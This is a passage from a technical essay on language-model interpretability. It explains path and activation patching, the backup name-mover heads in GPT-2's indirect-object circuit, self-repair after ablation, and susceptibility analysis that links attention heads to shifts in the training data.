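They also used the formula in reverse, identifying the perturbed gene from u = Σ⁻¹ΔX and a statistical model that favours few pushes. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92, which suggests that the responses contain gene-specific information. But they limited the final search to about 200 candidates that always included the correct gene. The target's own change in activity may also have revealed which gene it was.

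Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, provide clearer evidence of gene-specific effects. They subtracted the response common to all perturbations in a cell line, then averaged the remainder for each gene across several lines. By comparing new cells with these averages, they identified perturbed genes in an unseen cell line more accurately than deep-learning methods did. Their score gives equal weight to this comparison and to the drop in the candidate gene's own activity, so the comparison accounts for only part of this success.

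## Backup heads in the GPT-2 circuit for naming the right person

CIPHER uses random variation to predict how cells will respond, but a researcher studying a neural network can measure responses directly by changing any component and running the model again on the same text. Removing an important component can still have surprisingly little effect, because other components make up for the loss. One of the best-studied examples comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

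Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names and compared the two names' logits, the numbers the model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The indirect object's logit exceeded the subject's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

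### Activation patching and path patching

Both of the main methods use a second sentence, usually one with the same structure but different names. Activation patching has three steps:

1. Run the model on the second sentence and record the output of the component under study.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace that component's output with the recorded one.
3. Let all later components respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

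Because the change can spread through every later component, the result is a total response. Path patching measures the effect of one head (the sender) on one later part of the model (the receiver):

1. Run the model on both sentences and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the second sentence and holding every other head at its original output.
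3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the model on the original sentence once more, giving only the receiver its recorded value and recomputing everything after it.
5. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed prevents the sender's change from reaching the receiver through a third head. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the answer. Hyttinen and colleagues described this kind of experiment for measuring direct effects, but biologists can rarely carry it out in a cell.

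Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute during path patching, so a "direct" effect can pass through MLPs but not through another attention head. As in modular response analysis, whether a link is direct depends on which parts the researcher has chosen. A researcher who suspects that an MLP carries the signal can hold that MLP fixed too and rerun the test.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked back. Path patching from each head to the final residual stream picked out three heads in late layers that strongly favoured the right name. These heads gave most of their attention to that name, and in a separate test they copied whatever name they attended to in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers then used path patching to find the heads that influence these three, then the heads that influence those,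 and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| previous-token heads | 2 | record at each token which token came before it |
| induction heads | 4 | use that record to detect the repeated name and pass on its earlier position |
| duplicate-token heads | 3 | find the earlier occurrence of the repeated name directly |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
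| name movers | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| backup name movers | 8 | take over when the name movers are missing |

The researchers used activation patching to test the four S-inhibition heads. They recorded the heads' outputs on sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, so that Mary gave the drink. Inserting these outputs into the original run changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, which means the model now preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Reversing only the information about where the repeated name stood gave −0.99, while randomising only the information about which name it was gave 2.45, so the heads mainly pass on the name's position.

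The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. For example, adding "Mary had a good day" before the final clause made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one 23% of the time.

### A faithful circuit can miss the backups

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit is faithful, meaning that it performs the task about as well as the whole model. They ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backups or the negative name movers, came even closer to the whole model, so this test doesn't justify including the backups.

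The researchers found the backups only when they knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail at the task. The logit difference fell by just 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the damaged model, they found other heads that now wrote the right name to the output. They kept the eight heads with an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and one attends more to the wrong name.

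A stricter test, completeness, compares how the circuit and the whole model respond when the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced small discrepancies, but a search for the worst case found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore describes the intact model much better than it predicts the effects of removing heads.

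Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured in more detail how the backups take over. With their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response supports the answer. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately, similar to the negative epistasis between backup genes in yeast.

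### Why nobody needs to invert the table

Path patching measures direct links one at a time, so researchers don't need to calculate them from total responses. For small changes, the chain rule gives the derivative of any component's output with respect to any earlier component's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the derivatives of whole layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which form a table of 4,096 by 4,096 entries for each layer.

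These derivatives give the matrix B of the linear model directly. A single pass has no loops, so the sum over routes always ends. A missing perturbation is no longer a serious problem because the researcher can run it, and the calculation no longer requires dividing by a noisy determinant.

Some error remains. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, repeated the same interventions with a different batch size and got results that differed by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model, because the models ran in low-precision arithmetic. The derivatives also change between texts, so a matrix B for one sentence may not describe the next. The researcher still has to decide which texts to average over.

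Choosing the nodes is harder. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that neural networks pose almost the opposite difficulties to most real-world causal analysis. The researcher knows the causal graph exactly, down to each parameter, but the parameters have no obvious meaning, and it is unclear which groups of them to treat as units.

Wang and colleagues built the circuit from attention heads and left out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the later ones were removed together. The circuit therefore relies on MLP layers that its diagram does not show. Replacing each MLP layer with its individual neurons would add nearly 37,000 nodes. Although the researchers knew the exact wiring, they still had to group the heads themselves by inspecting attention patterns and running experiments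 designed for each class.

Loops return when a model writes more than one token, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. A change in one name can then alter everything that follows. A researcher can break this loop by fixing the text in advance and measuring only the next prediction.

Some models also run a block of layers more than once, as *Accordion* (2026) describes. The second pass comes after the first, so there is no loop if each pass is treated as a separate node. Retraining does create a loop, because changing a late component changes the training signal that earlier components receive. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a related effect, the response to small shifts in the training data.

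### A contribution of three and a loss of one

Suppose a head adds 3 units to the logit difference, and a later head adds 2 units more than usual when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 1. Ablation would therefore underestimate the head's importance by a factor of three, whereas path patching to the output would give the full 3.

Feedback causes the same confusion in cells. In a transformer, the compensation runs forward along a second route, and no signal returns to the ablated head. While the first head is working, it reduces the backup's contribution by 2 units. Its direct effect of 3 and indirect effect of −2 therefore give a total effect of 1. The two routes oppose each other like those in the opening section, which cancelled exactly.

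*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. In the example, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

The measurements for whole layers come from Chinchilla 7B, which has 32 layers. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later layers compensated more when the ablated layer had a larger direct effect on a prompt, and at layer 23 this relation explained 92% of the variance.

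The restored part came from two sources. A later attention layer contributed more, which the researchers named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the model's top answer also lowered it less. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from these MLPs.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still repairs itself, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

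Self-repair is less consistent on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families, using a million tokens for many of the models. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

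### Repair by rescaling

Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect of ablating a head in the last layer, with nothing but the normalisation after it:

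Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Here "logit" is the original score of the correct token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The result is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole score, not only to the ablated head's share.

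Normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most, averaged across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the ratio is unstable and they had to limit it to between 0 and 100%.

Later measurements attribute a smaller share of the repair to normalisation, although each calculates the share of a different quantity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair after ablating the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Other components supplied 0.51 by changing their contributions, and heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less. The final normalisation accounts for the remaining 0.14, or about 14%. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.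 Rescaling therefore contributes to repair but doesn't explain the backup heads.

MLP neurons can also produce repair when they stop cancelling part of a head's effect. If a head adds 1 unit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the net loss is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied between texts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of tokens.

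### Does ablation create the repair it measures?

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own results. They had first assumed that models have a dedicated mechanism for repairing themselves, but then found that part of the effect was a by-product of normalisation.

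The choice of ablation can create misleading effects. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Zeroing them removed a constant that the model depended on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

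Some compensation does appear without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues compared what successive layers write to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). This pattern was absent early in training. GPT-2 does not show it, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

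Other evidence suggests that GPT-2's backup heads also have a role in the undamaged model. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names on general text when no head had been removed. Perhaps these heads respond to a signal that a name is needed, but the earlier name movers usually supply the name first. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that repair also occurs after milder damage than removal, in a test that stored the weights of some Pythia-410M heads at deliberately poor 4-bit precision.

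*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) answers the objection most directly, by varying a signal within its normal range. The researchers asked four models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually changed each of these core neurons from its value on one statement to its value on the other. At each step, they measured how much other neurons, and other directions in the weights, contributed to the correct answer.

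Let λ be 1 when the core neurons have their normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues found that a later unit's contribution E followed a straight line:

E = a + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later units. It was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the core's signal or supported the answer more as that signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values to within about 9% of their range. On this account, most compensating units are already negatively coupled to the core in the normal run, and ablation reveals that coupling rather than activating the units.

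Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation checked. This need not conflict with the larger figures above, because removing a signal usually shrinks the residual stream, while reversing it may not. The same linear rule held for seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2's name circuit, all with negative slopes. The main study covers one task and units chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of compensating units may differ for other tasks and units.

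### Small changes and complete removal

If every backup responded in proportion to the missing signal, a researcher could predict the effect of removing a head by scaling up the effect of a small change. That prediction would be wrong for a backup with a threshold. For example, suppose the head that contributes 3 units has one of two possible backups, each of which adds 2 units when the head is gone. One responds in proportion to the missing signal, while the other does nothing until half of the signal is missing and then increases steadily.

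| Share of the head's signal removed | Loss without a backup | Loss with a proportional backup | Loss with a threshold backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Complete removal cannot distinguish the two backups, because the loss is 1 either way. A 1% change can distinguish them, but it does not reveal that the threshold backup exists. Multiplying the resulting loss of 0.03 by 100 predicts a loss of 3 on removal, three times the true value. More precise measurement would not help, because the threshold backup's derivatives of every order are exactly zero in the normal state. Even a non-linear expansion around that state would not detect it.

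Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this. A completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based on these quantities can tell them apart.

The range over which a linear analysis holds depends on the model and on what the researcher perturbs. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shrank the residual stream at one token by a chosen percentage, just before the first layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the change at the end of the model grew in proportion to the perturbation up to about 10%. By contrast, Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's tendency to oppose the previous one changed almost linearly over the whole range from deleting that layer's contribution to doubling it.

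The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found suggest that many compensating units have no sharp threshold. But each point is an average over hundreds of statement pairs, and averaging can hide thresholds. If a backup switched on abruptly in every sentence, but its thresholds were spread evenly across sentences between 0 and 100% of the signal removed, its average contribution would still rise in a straight line. Plotting the response for individual sentences would distinguish this from a backup that always responds in proportion to the signal removed.

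### Searching for dormant backups

Finding a threshold backup requires removing the main component first. Gong and colleagues measure how much ablating each remaining head changes the model's output, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much this effect grows when the main heads are removed. For the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small after setting aside the three name movers, this takes 284 measurements, while testing every pair of heads would take more than 10,000.

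The ranking recovered the eight documented backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, while the best score based on the intact model alone reached 0.67. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method had detected backups for the name movers specifically, rather than heads that react to any disturbance. A simpler method, closer to how Wang and colleagues first found the backups, did slightly better at 0.97, but it requires knowing the right and wrong answers in advance.

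Evidence from other tasks is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair more often than not, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. The method also needs a starting list of main components, which ablating heads one at a time may not supply if several heads back each other up. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in small transformers trained to sort, removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, whereas removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

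Removing components together can also do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. *Accordion* measured the effect of skipping the second pass through three adjacent layers. The separate effects added up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a unit of prediction error), but skipping all three together increased the error by only 8.07. For three layers spaced further apart, the separate effects added up to 16.32, close to the joint effect of 16.49.

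## Attention heads grouped by their response to changes in training data

Ablation and patching disturb a model while its weights stay fixed. Because the weights come from training, a researcher can also disturb the training data and calculate how each component would respond. Baker and colleagues did this for every attention head in a small transformer and collected the results in a response matrix. The heads are the measured parts, like genes in Perturb-seq, and the changes to the data are the perturbations. The researchers call the matrix entries susceptibilities, after the measure in physics of how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field.

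### From a data shift to a covariance

Let q be the distribution of the training text and q′ the distribution of some other text, such as computer code. Mixing in a small share h of the new text gives

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′.

The loss L(w) is the average prediction error on the training text when the model has weights w. On the mixture the loss becomes L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the training text.

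Retraining the model on every mixture would be expensive, and each run would end at a single set of weights that depends partly on chance. Baker and colleagues instead use a probability distribution over weights, which favours those with a low loss:

p_h(w) ∝ g(w) exp(−nβ[L(w) + hΔL(w)]).

The factor g(w) is a bell curve centered on the trained weights w*, which keeps the distribution close to the model under study. The number nβ sets how strongly the distribution avoids weights with a higher loss.

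Let φ(w) be some quantity that describes one head, and ⟨φ⟩_h its average over p_h. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the new text comes in, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, at h = 0.

To calculate it, notice that p_h is p₀ multiplied by exp(−nβhΔL) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Therefore

⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ exp(−nβhΔL)⟩₀ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩₀.

At h = 0 the numerator equals ⟨φ⟩₀ and changes at the rate −nβ⟨φΔL⟩₀. The denominator equals 1 and changes at the rate −nβ⟨ΔL⟩₀. The quotient rule then gives

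χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩₀ − ⟨φ⟩₀⟨ΔL⟩₀) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

A researcher can therefore calculate the response to any number of data shifts from the unperturbed distribution alone. CIPHER uses the same relation for cells, but there it depends on the assumption that a perturbation tilts the distribution exponentially. Here the tilt follows from the way Baker and colleagues define p_h, so the relation is exact.

However, it is exact only for that distribution. Ordinary training follows gradients to one set of weights instead of drawing them at random from p_h. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites some theoretical and experimental support for the idea that training finds solutions that are more probable under this kind of distribution, but calls the idea a hypothesis.

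### A worked example

Suppose that a head has only four possible weight settings, all equally likely before the data change. Let φ be the increase in the loss on the training text compared with the best setting. The numbers are invented:

| Setting | φ | ΔL for text A | ΔL for text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

For text A, the average of φΔL is 0.07 and the product of the averages is 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, so χ = −0.025. For text B, the same calculation gives χ = +0.025. With nβ = 30, replacing 1% of the data with text A should change the average of φ by 30 × 0.01 × (−0.025) = −0.0075. Reweighting the four settings directly gives the same result to four decimal places.

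The linear formula becomes less accurate for larger shifts. Replacing 10% of the data with text A lowers the average of φ by 0.068, while the formula predicts 0.075. For a complete replacement, the formula predicts a fall of 0.75, which is impossible because the average starts at 0.15 and φ is never negative. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the definition to distributions other than the training distribution, so a researcher can recalculate the slope partway through the shift.

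The example also shows what the signs mean. Settings that harm the head's general performance harm its predictions on text A even more, so the head seems to help predict text A. Baker and colleagues say that a head with a negative susceptibility "expresses" the text. On text B, the loss (φ + ΔL plus a constant) falls as φ rises, so the harmful settings improve predictions, as if the head normally hindered them. Baker and colleagues call this suppression.

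### Sampling nearby weights

Nobody can average exactly over all the possible settings of three million weights. Baker and colleagues estimate the averages with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that wanders randomly around the trained model. Each step uses a small batch of text to move the weights slightly downhill in loss, pulls them back towards their trained values, and adds random noise. In its standard form, a step of size ε is

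w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise.

The noise has variance 1, and γ sets the strength of the pull. Baker and colleagues used γ = 300, which lets a weight vary by about 1/√300, or 0.06, in directions where the loss is flat. They ran four chains of 100 draws each for the measurements on individual tokens.

For each head, the sampler moves only that head's weights and holds the rest of the model at its trained values. It records φ, the increase in the loss on ordinary training text, and ΔL. A separate run moves all the weights. Up to a constant factor for each head, the susceptibility is then

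χ = −⟨φΔL⟩_head + ⟨φ⟩_head⟨ΔL⟩_all.

The run with all the weights is needed because φ counts only settings in which the rest of the model has its trained weights, and a data shift also changes how probable those settings are. Every head's susceptibility therefore includes the same quantity ⟨ΔL⟩_all, multiplied by a number specific to the head.

### Sixteen heads and twenty thousand tokens

The model is the two-layer, sixteen-head transformer from the opening section, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The data shifts come from subsets of the Pile and a similar set of code. These subsets include court opinions, patents, emails and mathematics problems.

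Perturbing the training data with a whole dataset can hide how strongly a head responds to individual tokens, because its responses to different tokens can cancel. For one head, the positive values over about 163,000 tokens of web text added up to 128,026 and the negative values to −130,095. Baker and colleagues therefore also calculated the susceptibility to each token separately, by making one token slightly more common after one context. In theory, averaging these values over a dataset gives the susceptibility to the whole dataset. The measured averages had a correlation of 0.96 with the separate whole-dataset estimates.

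The token-level values also depend on context. For the first head in layer 0, the token "to" had positive values in ordinary English sentences in scientific papers and negative values inside the papers' math formatting commands.

Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each dataset and standardised the values for each head to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. This method finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variation, then the pattern that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

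| Component | Share in layer 0 | Share in layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 95.34% | 99.14% | all about equally | word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| second | 1.83% | 0.39% | the induction circuit against the rest | word endings against repeated sequences |
| third | 0.73% | 0.11% | several heads, including three that help match brackets | closing brackets, among others |

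The repeated sequences are pairs of tokens that have already appeared together in the text, although the second token rarely follows the first in general. Induction heads help predict these pairs. In layer 0, the second component separated the two previous-token heads and a related current-token head from the other five heads. In layer 1, it separated the two induction heads from the other six. Baker and colleagues report that this component picked out the induction circuit in all four models they examined, which had the same design but different random seeds.

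### Testing the second component

The analysis divides the heads into groups but does not show what each group does. Baker and colleagues could identify the induction circuit because earlier studies of the same model, using ablation and attention patterns, had established which heads belonged to it. In an unfamiliar model, a researcher would have a group of heads and a list of tokens, and would need other experiments to determine the group's function.

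The calculation did not use the earlier labels, so the agreement is still informative. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways. If all were equally likely, the chance of matching the known circuit in both layers would be about 1 in 16,000. A chance match is more likely than that because the researchers could choose which component to interpret, but coincidence is still an unlikely explanation because they found the circuit in all four models.

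The second component's small share of the variance is a more serious concern, especially in layer 1. A component can be small because the heads have so much in common. Once the first component is removed, the second accounts for about 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1, compared with 14% if that variance were spread evenly over the seven remaining components. The second component is therefore the main difference between the heads, but it depends on measuring small differences between very similar columns.

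Some of that similarity may come from the estimation formula. Standardising the heads removes the multiplier on the shared term ⟨ΔL⟩_all, so the term looks the same in each head. If the term is large, it will produce a dominant first component with equal loadings, even if the heads' own contributions differ considerably. Calculating the two parts of the formula separately would show how much of the first component comes from the shared term.

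Baker and colleagues drew the 20,000 tokens ten times to check whether the components were stable, and the patterns changed little. All ten draws used the same sampled weights, so an error in those weights would affect them all in the same way. The models with other seeds are a better check for such an error.

They also analysed the heads' susceptibilities to whole datasets at many points during training. The second component again separated the other layer-1 heads from the induction heads. This confirms part of the result, although the match in layer 0 was less clean. The two analyses are also not fully independent, because the whole-dataset values are averages of the token-level ones.

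The clean division also depends on how the matrix is prepared. When Wang and colleagues analysed both layers of the same model together in *Embryology of a Language Model*, the second component mainly separated layer 0 from layer 1, and the induction circuit appeared as a difference in the size of the loadings within each layer. Wang and Murfet note that the division is also less clear without standardising each head.

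Wang and Murfet report that, before standardisation, every head has a positive average susceptibility to repeated sequences, including the induction heads. Taken literally, the sign rule would mean that these positive values show induction heads suppressing the sequences they help to predict. The induction circuit therefore expresses these sequences only relative to each head's average and to the other heads.

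Baker and colleagues also compared the susceptibilities with two more familiar measurements. For two heads and two datasets, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss after the head was ablated. The sign of a susceptibility also did not reliably match the direction in which the head's output weights push the token's score. Susceptibilities are therefore not just a substitute for ablation that takes more compute, but neither measurement confirms the individual values. The evidence is stronger for the method's groupings of heads than for the claim that a particular head suppresses a particular token.

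### Groups without links

Inverting the susceptibility matrix, as in modular response analysis, would not identify which heads directly affect each other, because the insulation condition fails. A change in the training data alters the loss that all the heads share, so it can act directly on every head, and adding more text would not change this.

The heads in the induction circuit respond alike, but this does not show that the previous-token heads feed the induction heads. Genes that share a regulator can also respond alike without acting on each other. The induction heads cannot feed the previous-token heads because they are in later layers, and path patching can test whether the previous-token heads feed them.

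The patterns themselves are not fully determined either. Baker and colleagues suppose that text contains many underlying patterns, which they call modes, and that each data shift contains some mixture of them. The response matrix X, arranged with a row for each data shift and a column for each head, is then a product:

X = CP.

C contains the amount of each mode in each data shift, and P contains each head's response to each mode. Many pairs of C and P give the same X, because one can mix the modes in C and undo the mixing in P. Principal component analysis chooses one solution by requiring the patterns to be uncorrelated and ordering them by variance. The modes in real text need not follow those rules. For example, the second component contrasts word endings with repeated sequences, which may be two separate patterns that the analysis has combined.

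### Watching the circuit form

Wang and colleagues tracked the susceptibilities through training and compared the method to how biologists group co-regulated genes. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads form, the second component's share of the variance among repeated-sequence tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

They also mapped the tokens with UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together in two dimensions. Space and newline tokens formed a group that stuck out from the main body, which they named the spacing fin. Tokens further out along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces, so the model may contain a mechanism that counts spaces. All four models developed a fin, but it broke away from the main body during training in only two of them.

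UMAP can create groups that do not exist in the original data, so Wang and colleagues varied its settings widely and ignored anything that did not appear in every version. They also confirmed that average susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces. They have not found the mechanism behind the fin, which does not belong to any obvious small set of heads. The fin is a lead for further experiments and, unlike the induction circuit, was not known beforehand.

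### Changing the data to change the circuit

If the response matrix predicts how a change in the data affects the heads, a researcher can also use it in reverse. Let the vector dμ list the desired changes in the heads, and let dh list the changes in the weight given to each token. With one row of χ for each head and one column for each token, the linear relation is dμ = χdh, leaving out the constant nβ. Its smallest solution is

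dh = χ⁺dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse for matrices that are not square. The pseudoinverse divides each component by its strength, so it greatly magnifies errors in the weak components, as inverting a noisy table of gene responses does. Wang and Murfet avoided much of this problem by targeting only the second component, for which the formula reduces to giving more or less weight to the tokens at one end of it.

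They retrained the small transformer with tokens that scored strongly on the repeated-sequence side of the component counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, using four random seeds for each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and had stronger attention patterns. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three.

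In one model from each group, the second component explained 0.98% of the variance with a weight of zero, 2.96% with the normal weight, and 2.16% with a weight of four, even though the circuit was stronger at four than at the normal weight. We can therefore use the share of variance to detect that the circuit is missing, but not to reliably measure the circuit's strength.

The experiment shows that the second component identifies data that the circuit needs. It is a weaker test of the susceptibility theory, because anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect them to disappear when repeated sequences no longer contribute to training. A useful control would remove the same number of tokens, chosen by a simple rule for repetition. Removing the tokens also raised the model's loss on ordinary text and changed its responses to numbers and word endings.

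In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to decide whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, such as ")(". A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Its accuracy on the missing sequences shows which rule it learned, since checking the nesting would give an accuracy of 1 and counting would give 0.

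They measured susceptibilities in models that had learned each rule, and looked for training examples to which the two kinds of model responded differently. One type was a correctly nested sequence with two extra closing brackets at the end. Another had nearly equal numbers of both brackets, with the closing ones tending to come first. They added more of each type to the training data in turn and trained 100 models on each version:

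| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|
| original | 0.310 |
| more almost-nested sequences | 0.004 |
| more almost-equal sequences | 0.497 |

Adding almost-nested sequences should make the nesting rule harder to maintain and, as predicted, all 100 models learned to count instead. Adding almost-equal sequences shifted the results towards the nesting rule, also as predicted. Both rules classify all the added examples correctly, so these shifts did not happen because one rule gave wrong answers on the new data.

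The explanation matched the results in only one of the two cases. The theory predicts that training favours the solution with the lower local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution. Almost-nested sequences raised this coefficient for the nesting models and barely changed it for the counting models, as intended. Almost-equal sequences should have raised it for the counting models. Instead, it fell for both kinds, and more for the nesting models, so the nesting rule still gained an advantage, though not in the way intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have failed, which is plausible because they removed about a third of the original examples to make room for the new ones.

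*Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the approach to reward models, with the aim of removing their biases. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, so each perturbation gives more weight to one prompt together with its preferred and rejected answers.

### Hundreds of clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, but grouped tokens instead of heads. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and removed the component common to all the heads. They then linked each token to those with the most similar responses and searched for sets of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

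The search found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for formatting. Letters such as h, u and y shared a cluster when they appeared as variables after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues had a language model label the clusters and then reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

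Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's internal activity into a larger set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14-million-parameter model. A token can also activate several features but belongs to at most one cluster. For these reasons, they treat the match as evidence that the two methods find similar structure, but don't expect a one-to-one correspondence.

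The clusters also held together when the susceptibilities were recalculated in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search of the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the drop may reflect the difficulty of sampling and comparing responses in more dimensions. These results show which pieces of text a model treats alike, but they do not assign each cluster to a module of heads, so they leave open whether the induction result has hundreds of counterparts in larger models.

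### Would the responses repeat in real training?

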